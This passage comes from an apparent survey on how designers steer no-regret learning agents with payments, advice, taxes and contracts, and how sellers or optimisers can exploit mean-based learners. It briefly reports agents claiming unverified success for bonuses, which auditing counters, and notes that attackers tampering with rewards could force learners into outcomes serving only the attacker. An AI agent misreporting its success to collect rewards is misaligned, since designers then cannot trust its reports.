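In some games the best equilibrium requires players to randomise, and payments alone can't lead learners there. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose one of two cafés. Each gains 1 if they meet and loses 1 if they don't, while Cara, who has no choice to make, loses 10 if they meet. The three payoffs total −8 when Ana and Ben meet and −2 when they don't, but staying apart isn't an equilibrium. The best equilibrium is for each to toss a coin, which gives an average total of −5.

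Suppose Ana and Ben see the designer's offers before each round and play an equilibrium of the game with those offers included, randomising only if they must. They then have no regret. If the designer offers little, they meet every time. Staying apart is an equilibrium only if she pays each of them at least 2 per round. She could instead make offers that force them to randomise, but Zhang and colleagues show that she then owes more than 2 whenever they stay apart. So either the outcome is bad or the payments don't vanish.

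The designer can solve this by giving advice. She tosses a coin for each of them and privately tells each which café to choose. If Ben follows his advice, Ana can't gain by ignoring hers, so "follow the advice" is a pure equilibrium of the game with advice, and the designer can pay for it as before. Because the designer made the tosses herself, she can check whether Ana went to the recommended café, whereas she couldn't tell from a single visit whether Ana had tossed a fair coin.

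Monderer and Tennenholtz had already shown that a designer can secure any mixed or correlated equilibrium among rational participants in this way at no cost. Zhang and colleagues prove that advice and vanishing payments can lead learners to any Bayes-correlated equilibrium. This broader class covers anything a mediator who sees the whole game could sustain through private recommendations that players are willing to follow. However, advice makes the game larger. A game with 100 possible endings can grow to have as many as a million, even though the designer stops advising once two players have disobeyed, and the guarantees weaken as the game grows.

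### Targets that are not equilibria

If players would gain by leaving the target, the designer has to keep paying them to stay. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two players who decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The designer knows the conditions and can send the players a public signal as well as pay them. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that she cannot reach some targets even by combining signals with vanishing payments, and they derive a minimum payment per round for these cases. For rational participants, the price formula from *K-Implementation* also gives a minimum payment, such as the 2 per round that keeps Ana and Ben on the fast provider.

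A signal before the first round can still save time if it makes players likely to start with the right action, because they then have less to learn. With two actions and a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, the bound from Yorulmaz and colleagues falls by about 28 per cent if players' initial chance of choosing the right action is 90 per cent instead of 50 per cent. The rate at which the bound shrinks over the rounds stays the same.

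A designer can do much more if she can take money away as well as give it. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) lets her change the payoffs of any outcome, at a cost proportional to the change in payoffs for the outcome that occurs. The method keeps the target outcome's payoffs unchanged and changes the others so that the target becomes strictly dominant.

Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to volunteer. If both do, each gets 0.6, but one who lets the other do the work gets 0.9. Payoffs have to stay between 0 and 1. The designer can replace the game with this one:

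| | Other neighbour volunteers | Other neighbour doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Don't volunteer | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Volunteering is now better by 0.2 whatever the other neighbour does, and when both volunteer the designer leaves the payoffs unchanged and pays nothing. If each neighbour's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, each fails to volunteer at most 5,000 times, so together they miss the target in at most 1 per cent of rounds. The total cost grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the target need not be an equilibrium of the original game. Ma and colleagues also deal with targets whose payoffs are already at the edge of the permitted range, so the designer can't make the alternatives worse. The designer then temporarily changes the payoffs at the target too, and phases the change out slowly enough for the players to learn.

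The power to punish therefore removes the main limits on steering, but few designers have it over people who are free to leave. It is also more dangerous because, as Ma and colleagues point out, an attacker who can tamper with learners' rewards could use the same method to force them into an outcome that benefits only the attacker.

### Experiments

Steering seems to work far better in practice than the guarantees suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested their method for designers who see only the path of play, using learners that ran CFR+, a no-regret algorithm that tracks regret separately at each decision point and that researchers developed for poker. They used four small games:

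- a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game;
- Sheriff, in which a smuggler may load an illegal item and offer bribes, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect the cargo;
- Battleship on a two-by-two grid;
- a ridesharing game, in which two drivers race to serve requests on a map and neither gets a fare if they arrive together.

The researchers first computed a target equilibrium, which was the one with the highest total payoff or, in poker, the one best for the first player. The learners played ten rounds without payments before steering began. In every game, play moved to the target value. In most cases, a payment $P$ of 8 or less was enough to move the learners to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. Larger payments worked faster but cost more.

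This doesn't contradict the theorem about capped payments, because that theorem's proof uses a larger game for each higher cap, and the games tested here had only two or three players. Zhang and colleagues considered the values of $\alpha$ and $P$ in the scheme's theorem too extreme, so they instead kept $P$ fixed and adjusted the bonus according to how far the players currently were from the target. The results are good evidence that this modified version works on a well-behaved algorithm such as CFR+, but little evidence about learners that are noisier or that try to get larger payments from the designer.

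In a smaller test, two players used multiplicative weights in a version of the stag hunt. Without payments, they ended up at the worse equilibrium from three of four starting points. Payments led them to the better equilibrium.

### What the designer has to know

The theorems assume that the designer knows the game, but for games with one move each, the payment formula doesn't contain the players' payoffs, so she needs to know only their range and that the target is an equilibrium. If the target isn't an equilibrium, the scheme can fail badly. Suppose Ana would gain 0.05 by leaving the target while Ben stays. In a run of a million rounds, the bonus of 0.089 is enough to keep her there. In a run of 100 million rounds, the designer sets the bonus at 0.028, and Ana learns to leave. Ben stays and collects 1.028 in nearly every round, a payment the designer never expected to make. A smaller bonus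 requires more exact knowledge of the game, so aiming for very low average payments is risky.

A more basic problem is that payments cannot always induce the desired choices when players have private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which the designer wants a player to choose U in one situation and D in another, but sees only the player's choice, not the situation. If the other player takes a certain action, D pays 7 more than U in the first situation, and U pays 1 more than D in the second. The designer would then have to add at least 7 more to U than to D for the first situation and at least 1 more to D than to U for the second, which is impossible because the added payments cannot depend on the situation.

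The designer also has to know how fast the players learn, because she sets the bonus using an assumed limit on their regret. If their true regret is four times that limit, the guarantee after a million rounds is that they are off the target at most 36 per cent of the time, instead of 9 per cent. If average regret stops falling, the guarantee stops improving. With two players whose average regret never drops below 0.02, no bonus can bring the guaranteed limit on payments below 0.8. This matters in practice because many of the Bing advertisers described earlier still had considerable regret after a week of frequent auctions.

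Finally, the players have to respond to the offers. Rational players will do so only if they believe the designer's promises. A learner that sees only the rewards it receives doesn't need to believe the promises, but the designer has to pay it early on, because it can't learn from a promise of later payment. If the learner also uses the rewards of actions it didn't take, someone has to tell it accurately what the designer would have paid for them.

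Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that even when an offer is credible, participants may collude to collect payments that the designer meant never to make. In their example with the two service providers, Ana and Ben earn 10 between them if they use different providers. If both use the fast one, they earn 6 from the provider plus the 10 promised to Ana, so they could split the 16 and each be better off. The designer can prevent this by promising only a little over 1 to Ana and a little over 4 to Ben, which would still make the intended choices dominant but leave nothing to gain from colluding. Monderer and Tennenholtz also leave open what happens when several designers with different targets make offers to the same participants.

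## Paying agents whose goals or learning rules are unknown

The designer in the previous section had to know that her target was an equilibrium, which depends on what the agents want. Often she doesn't know what they want or how they learn, and has to infer this from their behaviour while her payments keep changing that behaviour.

### Why a price search fails

Suppose an agent chooses in every round between action A, worth 0.7 to it, and action B, worth 0.3. The designer sees its choices but not these values, and wants to find the difference between them, which is 0.4. She could try a binary search. She would first offer 0.5 for B, then lower the offer if the agent switches to B and raise it if the agent stays with A. The lowest offer that makes the agent switch should equal the difference.

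This works if the agent responds only to the current offer, but a no-regret learner also responds to past rewards. If a mean-based learner has played 1,000 rounds without payments, A is ahead by 400 in total reward. An offer of 0.5 makes B better by only 0.1 per round, so the agent takes about 4,000 rounds to switch. A designer who gives up after 1,000 rounds will conclude that the gap is more than 0.5. Starting with a high offer leads the designer to underestimate the gap instead. After 1,000 rounds with an offer of 1, B is ahead by 600, and if the designer then cuts the offer to 0.3, the agent keeps choosing B for about 6,000 rounds.

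Waiting longer doesn't always help either, because a no-regret learner with negative regret can ignore offers for a long time.

### Payments that cancel the agent's preferences

In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang and colleagues get round this by adjusting the payments slightly in every round, against whatever the agent is doing. The designer offers a payment for every action. The payments for $m$ actions always add up to $m$, and none is above 2. After each round she updates them by

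$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big[p^t-\eta\,x^t\big],$$

where $p^t$ is the list of payments, $x^t$ lists the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest permitted list of payments. Actions that the agent favours become less well paid, and the others become better paid.

In the example, she starts by offering 1 for each action. While the agent prefers A, the payment for A falls and the payment for B rises by the same amount. Eventually B pays enough to attract the agent, and the payments start to move back. They may swing forever, but their averages approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. With those payments, either action brings the agent 1.5 in total. The difference between them, 0.4, is the gap she wanted to find.

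The proof treats the designer and the agent as opponents in a zero-sum game, in which the designer tries to minimize the agent's total reward. Her updating rule is a no-regret algorithm, so she does nearly as well as if she had fixed the payments at 0.8 and 1.2, which would have held the agent to 1.5 per round. The agent has no regret either, so at the average payments, neither action can be worth more than the agent earned. Apart from regret that vanishes over time, this means neither is worth more than 1.5. The two values and the two payments always add up to 3, so each action must be worth 1.5.

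This argument concerns totals over the whole run, so how slowly the agent reacts and when it switches don't matter. If the agent's total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt T$, the designer's estimate of the gap is off by at most about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds and 0.003 after a million. In general, if an agent has $m$ actions and regret of at most $C\sqrt T$, reaching a precision of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. In the two-action example, the designer pays about 1 per round while learning.

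### Using signals to separate several agents

With several agents, what Ana wants may depend on what Ben does, so the designer has to learn her preferences in a separate phase for each of his actions. In each of these phases, the designer sends Ben a signal that names an action and pays him 2 for taking it. The game itself is worth at most 1 to him, so obeying is better by at least 1 per round, and he soon obeys almost every time. Meanwhile, the designer sends Ana a signal reserved for the agent under study and uses the payment method above on her. If each agent has two actions, four phases cover the whole game, two to study Ana and two to study Ben.

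The signals work because Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent has low regret for each signal separately, for example by running a separate learning algorithm for each one. Without signals, Ana could do well enough in Ben's phases to build up a large negative regret, and her choices in her own phases would then reveal nothing. The assumption is a limitation because it excludes learners that pool their experience across signals.

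The number of rounds this takes is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and to a power of $M$, the number of possible combinations of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations. If each agent has regret of at most $\sqrt T$, the proven upper bound for a precision of 0.1 is about 25 trillion rounds, ignoring constants. The lower bound for the same case is only in the thousands, so a better method or proof might greatly reduce the upper bound. One part of the lower bound arises because each round reveals only one combination of actions, which is little information about a large game. The other arises because an agent that is allowed some regret can behave exactly as if its preferences were slightly different, so no method can reach a precision of $\varepsilon$ in fewer than $C^2/4\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

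The designer can't avoid large payments either. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one agent makes the others' choices irrelevant unless the designer pays it at least 1 in that round. She therefore has to pay at least 1 in every round where she learns anything about what the others want.

Even a designer who learns perfectly can find out only how each agent compares its own actions. In the stag hunt, she can learn that a hunter gains 0.5 by choosing stag over hare if the other hunter chooses stag, and loses 0.5 otherwise. She can't learn whether the hunters are better off when both choose stag or when both choose hare, because adding the same amount to both of Ana's payoffs whenever Ben chooses hare would change her welfare but not her behaviour. A designer who wants to make the agents better off therefore needs other information.

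### Which outcome is worth paying for

Once the designer knows the agents' preferences, she must choose a target. Zhang and colleagues let her maximise her own gain minus her payments. The steering scheme in the previous section required average payments to approach zero over time, but here she can keep paying indefinitely if the outcome is worth it. The solution is a correlated equilibrium with payments, which is a rule for giving the agents private advice and a payment for each combination of advice and actions, such that no agent gains by ignoring its advice.

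In the example with two service providers, a sole user gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one, and two users sharing a provider each get half as much. Suppose the designer owns the fast provider and gains $g$ each round that Ana and Ben both use it. As before, keeping them both there costs her 2 per round.

But she can get them to share the fast provider in two-thirds of rounds without paying them. She advises both to use it in those rounds, sends only Ana to the slow provider in one sixth of rounds, and sends only Ben there in the remaining sixth. When she advises Ana to use the fast provider, there is an 80 per cent chance that Ben is also using it. Ana then expects 3.6 from either provider, so Ana has no reason to disobey. When she advises Ana to use the slow provider, Ana gets 4 by following the advice and would get only 3 by joining Ben.

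Paying to keep both on the fast provider every time is worthwhile for the designer when $g$ exceeds 6. If $g$ is 3, she earns an average of 2 per round by giving free advice, but would earn only 1 by paying. If $g$ is 10, she earns 8 by paying and only about 6.7 by giving free advice.

For a known game, linear programming finds the best correlated equilibrium with payments efficiently. Let $F^*$ be its value to the designer per round. Zhang and colleagues prove two limits:

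- Some no-regret learners hold her to at most $F^*$ plus a term that shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$, even if she knows the game from the start.
- A designer who starts out knowing nothing about the agents' preferences can earn at least $F^*$ minus a term that shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, whichever no-regret algorithms they use.

To achieve the second, she learns the agents' preferences, computes the best equilibrium for her estimates, and then steers the agents to it with a bonus for following advice. The bonus is slightly more than twice her estimation error, so a mistake about what an agent wants can't make ignoring the advice attractive. Starting without knowing the preferences adds a long and expensive learning phase, but the rate is still $T^{-1/4}$, the same as for the steering scheme for known games.

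Payments are essential to this result. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a player who can influence a learner only through its own actions in the game. A player that knew the learner's payoffs could get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by committing to one fixed mix of actions and letting the learner respond optimally. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs, and proves that whatever the player does, there is a no-regret learner against which it falls short of this value by a constant amount per round in one of them. The learner's behavior doesn't reveal which game it is in. An agent has more difficulty hiding its preferences when a designer can pay for each action separately, because acting on false preferences means turning down money and accumulating regret. Without payments, the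 player has to know more about the learning rule. It can succeed, for instance, if the learner has only two actions and every update raises the learner's payoff.

### When the learning rule is unknown

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study the reverse case, in which the designer knows the game but not how the agents learn. They assume the agents are Markovian, meaning that their next strategy depends only on their current strategy and the current rewards, including payments. They make this assumption partly because people tend to rely on recent experience. But multiplicative weights with a constant step size also fits it, since the current probabilities contain everything relevant about the past, and the next probabilities depend only on these and the latest rewards.

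The designer has only one run with the real agents and can't reset them. However, she has a list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one, so she can train a payment policy beforehand by simulating them all. She trains it to maximise the quality of the final outcome minus the total paid, averaged over the candidates. The policy uses the whole history because the agents' past responses help identify which rule they follow.

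One experiment used a stag hunt in which each hunter gets 5 if both choose stag and 2 if neither does. The agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer had 500 steps. Success meant a final total payoff within 0.01 of the best possible.

| Payment policy | Success, slower learners | Amount paid | Success, faster learners | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for slower learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
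| Trained for faster learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the rate as it goes | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer who overestimates how fast the agents learn pays too little and usually fails to steer them, while one who underestimates it succeeds but overpays by almost half. Inferring the learning rate avoids most of the extra cost, but it is less reliable when the agents learn more slowly.

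Another experiment had ten agents, all of whom had to cooperate for the designer to gain anything. Some were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when payments were high, so the payments lasted longer. Each agent could be one of three types, which made 59,049 possible combinations. Huang and colleagues trained a separate policy to choose payments that would reveal the types, and it identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

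These methods need hundreds of steps, while the general bound for ten agents is trillions of steps. But they give no guarantee if the true learning rule is not on the list, and the designer must already know the agents' payoffs.

### Designers trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers had started to train designers by trial and error several years earlier. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planner to simple two-player games. The planner could reward or fine each player after seeing their actions, and wanted the players' total payoff to be as high as possible. Standard reinforcement learning works badly here because payments don't affect this total directly. They affect it only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead and adjusts its payment rule by

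$$\Delta\theta_p=\eta_p\sum_i\eta_i\big(\nabla_p\nabla_iV_i^{p}\big)^{\top}\nabla_iV.$$

Here $\theta_p$ describes the payment rule, $V_i^p$ is player $i$'s expected payment, $V$ is the total payoff, and the $\eta$s are step sizes. The first factor in the sum measures how a change in the rule would alter player $i$'s next learning step, and the second measures how that step would alter $V$.

In the prisoner's dilemma example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2. The planner finds that larger bonuses for cooperation push the players in a direction that raises the total, so it increases the bonus until it exceeds 1 and the players start to cooperate. Once cooperation is common, the planner replaces the bonus with a fine for defection,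 which it rarely has to impose.

The table gives the probability that both players cooperate after 4,000 episodes. In chicken, defecting pays only against a player who cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner with exact values | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Same, 4,000 episodes after its removal | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
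| Planner with estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The stag hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium, was the only game in which players reliably kept cooperating without the planner. The last row is the more realistic test, since a real planner would rarely know exactly how its payments affect the players' learning. When the planner used estimates instead, cooperation was less common and average payments were several times higher.

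### Taxes and taxpayers that learn together

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to income tax. Four or ten agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money, and some earn more per house than others. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. A planner sets the rate for each income bracket at the start of each year, and the agents share the revenue equally. Each agent learns to maximise its utility, which rises with its money and falls with its labour. The planner learns to maximise social welfare, measured either as average utility with more weight on the poor or as equality multiplied by productivity.

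When the agents and the planner learn at the same time, each faces a changing problem, because new tax rates change which activities are profitable and new behaviour changes the effect of a given tax rate. Early in training, agents that still earn little may also lose so much to labour costs and taxes that they stop exploring. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in labour costs first and taxes later. They also made the tax rates highly random at first, so that the agents learned to respond to a wide range of taxes before the planner began to optimise them.

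The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates optimal tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy of 100 agents who each make one decision, as the formula assumes, the trained planner set nearly the same tax rates as the formula. On the open version of the full map with four agents, the planner beat the formula by 8 per cent on weighted utility and 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), had reported a 16 per cent gain in equality times productivity.

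The comparison is reasonably fair because the researchers gave the formula the assumed response to tax that worked best, about 3, rather than the 0.87 that a standard regression on the simulated data would have suggested. Much of the difference arose because agents trade with each other. When the top builder faced higher taxes, it bought less material, which lowered the incomes of agents in much lower brackets. The formula leaves out such effects. The planner achieved its gains even though high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates.

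*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare measure and on assuming that agents can respond only in ways the model includes. Real taxpayers can emigrate or hide income, for example. The result is better evidence that two-level training can work than that any particular tax is good.

### Contracts for results

Unlike a tax planner, who sees incomes, a designer who hires an agent may see only results. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies payments for results, which economists call contracts, in tasks with many steps.

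Suppose that at each step, effort costs the agent 0.8 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while doing nothing is free and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Success is worth about 1.56 to the designer. A payment of 1 for success is just enough to make effort worthwhile, because effort then raises the agent's expected pay by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9. The designer keeps 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 if she offers nothing.

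But if she offers 0.99, the agent stops working and her average falls to about 0.06. A designer who slightly misestimates the agent's costs can therefore lose nearly everything. To guard against this, Ivanov and colleagues suggest paying a little extra, which they call nudging. A payment of 1.05 would cost her only 0.045 more per step.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the designer's best contracts given how the agent responds. For a task with $T$ steps, they prove that this reaches an equilibrium after at most $T+1$ repetitions. The contracts for the last step become optimal first, then those for the step before, and so on back to the start. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning the designer's contract is optimal at every point the task might reach. She can't save money by threatening to offer nothing after an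 early failure, because once the failure has happened she prefers to offer the usual contract.

The theorem avoids the instability of simultaneous training because each side finishes optimising before the other moves. With neural networks, each side can optimise only approximately, but the learned contracts still came within 1–2 per cent of the best possible value in randomly generated decision trees, even without nudging.

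Ivanov and colleagues then used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so the total reward is highest if each agent leaves the other's coins alone, which self-interested agents don't do. With the trained designer's payments, the agents achieved the same total as fully cooperative ones, and the payments came to just over 30 per cent of it. The designer's contracts were meant to make the recommended action best whatever the other agent did, as in *K-Implementation*. A simpler rule with the same budget, which paid each agent a constant share of the total, did much worse because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

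During training, this designer needs access to the agent's own estimates of what each action is worth. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proposes a method that works without that access. The designer holds each offer fixed for a long batch of episodes, counts how often the agent accepts, and finds the smallest sufficient payments by binary search. She then uses those payments to direct the agent while she learns which actions are best overall. By Helou's theorem, average welfare approaches the maximum if the batches are long enough relative to the agent's regret.

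The theorem's condition on the agent seems too weak to guarantee that a designer can steer it. The condition compares the agent only with the policy that would be best for it without payments, so an agent that ignored every payment would satisfy it. Low regret within each batch would be a more suitable condition, because it would also exclude agents that respond too slowly for an ordinary price search to work. Helou's simulation gives a Q-learning agent a fixed subsidy for cleaning up pollution. The subsidy reduces pollution and raises welfare, but the simulation doesn't test the method.

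Simple contracts may be easier for both sides to learn. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) consider an agent that receives a fixed share of the value of its output and secretly chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend. If $\tau$ is the smallest share at which the agent would do any work with a given model, the designer does best with that model by offering $\sqrt\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.04, she offers 20 per cent, the agent produces 80 per cent of the model's maximum quality, and she keeps 64 per cent of the maximum value. She may do better with a larger share if it makes the agent switch to a stronger model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their formulas to six pairs of open-weight models. When the designer and the agent both used bandit algorithms, which learn only from the options they try, they settled close to the predicted contract.

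The designer must also be able to check the results. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports tests in which bonuses for an agent's unverified claims of success cost the designer a great deal but had almost no effect on the agent's true success rate. A fuller scheme, which included audits and gave the agent more authority as it proved itself, raised the designer's net gain by 33 per cent.

### Whether learned payments work on new agents

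Payments learned in simulation are useful only if they also work on new agents. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game by fixing the learned payment rule and training new agents from scratch. The total payoff and the share paid out stayed close to their training levels, and the new agents followed the recommendations in 80–90 per cent of situations. On a smaller grid, the designer needed a form of nudging to get good results. The new agents used deep Q-learning, as the original agents had, so the test doesn't show whether the payments work on agents with other learning rules.

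*MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) tested a designer on less familiar agents. It first trained the designer on many simulated agents so that it would adapt quickly to a new one, an approach called meta-learning, and gave it a model that predicts the agent's next action. Every intervention had a cost. The designer then faced agents that differed in how they balanced trying new actions against repeating ones that had worked before, after at most one practice run. It did better than designers with only meta-learning or only the predictive model, but its success still depended on how much the agents explored. The practice run also requires a separate copy of the agent, which a designer dealing with people or other companies' software may not have.

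Payments can also fit one environment too closely. Some of the AI Economist's ten-agent maps have a resource-rich half and a resource-poor half, separated by water. When the two most skilled builders started in the rich half, the planner that maximised equality times productivity taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the poor half, it taxed the higher incomes at higher rates. Zheng and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts well. It also suggests that a schedule trained on one map could do badly on another, which their comparisons don't measure.

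## How a designer can exploit a learner, and how learners can resist

Mean-based learners are slow to abandon an action with a good record, which makes them expensive to steer. A designer can also profit from this slowness by making an action attractive for a while, then making it expensive while they are still choosing it.

### An item that starts out free

Braverman and colleagues show how this works with one seller and one buyer. The seller offers one item per round, and the buyer's value for it changes at random from round to round. The value is 1/4 half the time, and otherwise equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. In a single round with a rational buyer, the seller can do no better than post a price. Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn her 1/4 on average, because doubling the price halves the chance of a sale. Keeping any of these prices for 1,200 rounds therefore earns her 300 on average.

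Now suppose the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm such as multiplicative weights, with a separate record for each of its three values. The seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the remaining 600. For each value, the algorithm compares the bids by what they would have earned if the buyer had had that value in every round. The table shows these earnings for the bid of 1.

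| Buyer's value | Record of the bid of 1 after 600 rounds | Change per round after that | When the buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 150 | −3/4 | Round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −1/2 | Round 1,200, when the game ends |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Never |

From round 601 to round 800, the buyer pays 1 in every round, whatever its value, so the seller collects 200. In the last 400 rounds, the buyer still pays 1 whenever its value is 1/2 or 1, which is half the time, so the seller collects another 200. Her total is 400, a third more than the best fixed price would earn. The buyer earns a profit of 150 over the whole run, compared with 300 at a fixed price of 1/4.

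The buyer has no regret. When its value was 1/2, for example, it broke even overall, and always bidding 0 would also have earned it nothing. Braverman and colleagues point out that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 looks obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A bidder that sees a sudden run of high prices can't tell whether they will last.

### How much a seller can take

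Braverman and colleagues prove that if the seller offers more bids, her revenue against any mean-based buyer can come arbitrarily close to the full value of the items, which is 600 in the example. She times the free and expensive periods of the different bids so that the buyer wins every round, however much it values the item, and finishes with almost no profit. The same schedule works for every distribution of values, so she doesn't need to know how likely each value is.

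This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that rules out such bids loses less, but the seller can still beat a fixed price. Suppose she accepts bids of 1/4 and 1/2. A bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2. A bid of 1/4 loses for the first 400 rounds, and after that it wins and costs 1/4. Over 1,200 rounds, the buyer's three values bring in the following amounts:

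- With a value of 1/4, the buyer bids 1/4 and starts winning after round 400. It pays 100 in total.
- With a value of 1/2, it bids 1/2 for the first 400 rounds (a tiny discount would make this better than not buying) and then switches to 1/4. It again pays 100 in total.
- With a value of 1, it bids 1/2 throughout and pays 150. The bid of 1/2 is ahead by 200 after 400 rounds, and the cheaper bid catches up by only 1/4 per round, so it draws level just as the game ends.

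The seller earns 350 in total. Braverman and colleagues' linear program shows that this is the most she can earn from this buyer, which never overbids. The best schedule is always a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time, so it is harder to recognise as exploitation than a free item that suddenly costs 1.

The seller's gain depends on how widely the values vary. In one family of examples with values between 1 and $H$, the seller earns 1 with the best fixed price and an amount proportional to $\ln\ln H$ with the falling reserve, while the full value of the items is about $\ln H$. If $H$ is a million, $\ln\ln H$ is about 2.6 and $\ln H$ is about 14.

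Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extend the first result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. With several buyers, the seller also has to find out who values the item most in each round, so she needs buyers with different values to make different bids. Her auction runs in phases. The first half of each phase is an ordinary second-price auction, in which the right bid for each value builds up a good record. In the second half, she adds large surcharges that take back the buyers' profits. The paper describes the auction as impractical and "not meant to guide practice". It also shows that the simpler result for buyers who never overbid doesn't extend to several buyers, because a falling reserve is then not always the best schedule.

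### Beating the commitment value

The same thing can happen outside auctions. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers any two-player game between a learner and a strategic player, called the optimiser. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is the most it could earn by committing to one fixed mix of actions. If none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against every no-regret learner. It plays the best mix, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other.

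The optimiser can sometimes earn much more against a mean-based learner. The following game is theirs, with a specific small number filled in. The optimiser chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the optimiser's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

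Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. Left loses its lead within about five rounds of the switch, and the learner moves to Right. Middle now earns 1 per round and would be the best choice, but its total stays negative until the game ends. The optimiser collects 2 per round for about 495 rounds, or 990 in total.

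The learner has no ordinary regret, because always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned it about 0. But it has a swap regret of about 495, which is what it would have gained by playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, any advantage per round that an optimiser gains over its Stackelberg value does too. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or one player's gain is always the other's loss.

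Low swap regret is also necessary to protect a learner in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimiser can beat its own Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The proof builds this game from a sequence of rewards on which the algorithm has high swap regret.

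Facing several learners at once can hurt the optimiser. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser earns less than its Stackelberg value. The learners' choices can become correlated, so the optimiser can be sure only of what it would earn if they responded with a correlated equilibrium.

### Contracts that stop paying

Nobody has found a method for computing the best way to exploit a mean-based learner in general games, but the answer is simple for one common type of contract, where a designer pays an agent for each success. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) prove that the designer's best plan against a mean-based agent is to offer one such contract for a while and then pay nothing. They call this a free-fall contract because the agent drops to lower and lower effort once the payments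 stop.

In the main example, a success is worth 1 to the designer. The agent can make a full effort, which costs it 1/2 and always succeeds, or a half effort, which costs it 1/6 and succeeds half the time. It can also make no effort, which costs nothing and never succeeds. A payment of 2/3 per success is just enough to get full effort, and a payment of 1/3 is just enough to get half effort. Either way, the designer keeps 1/3 per round on average, or 400 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed contract earns her more.

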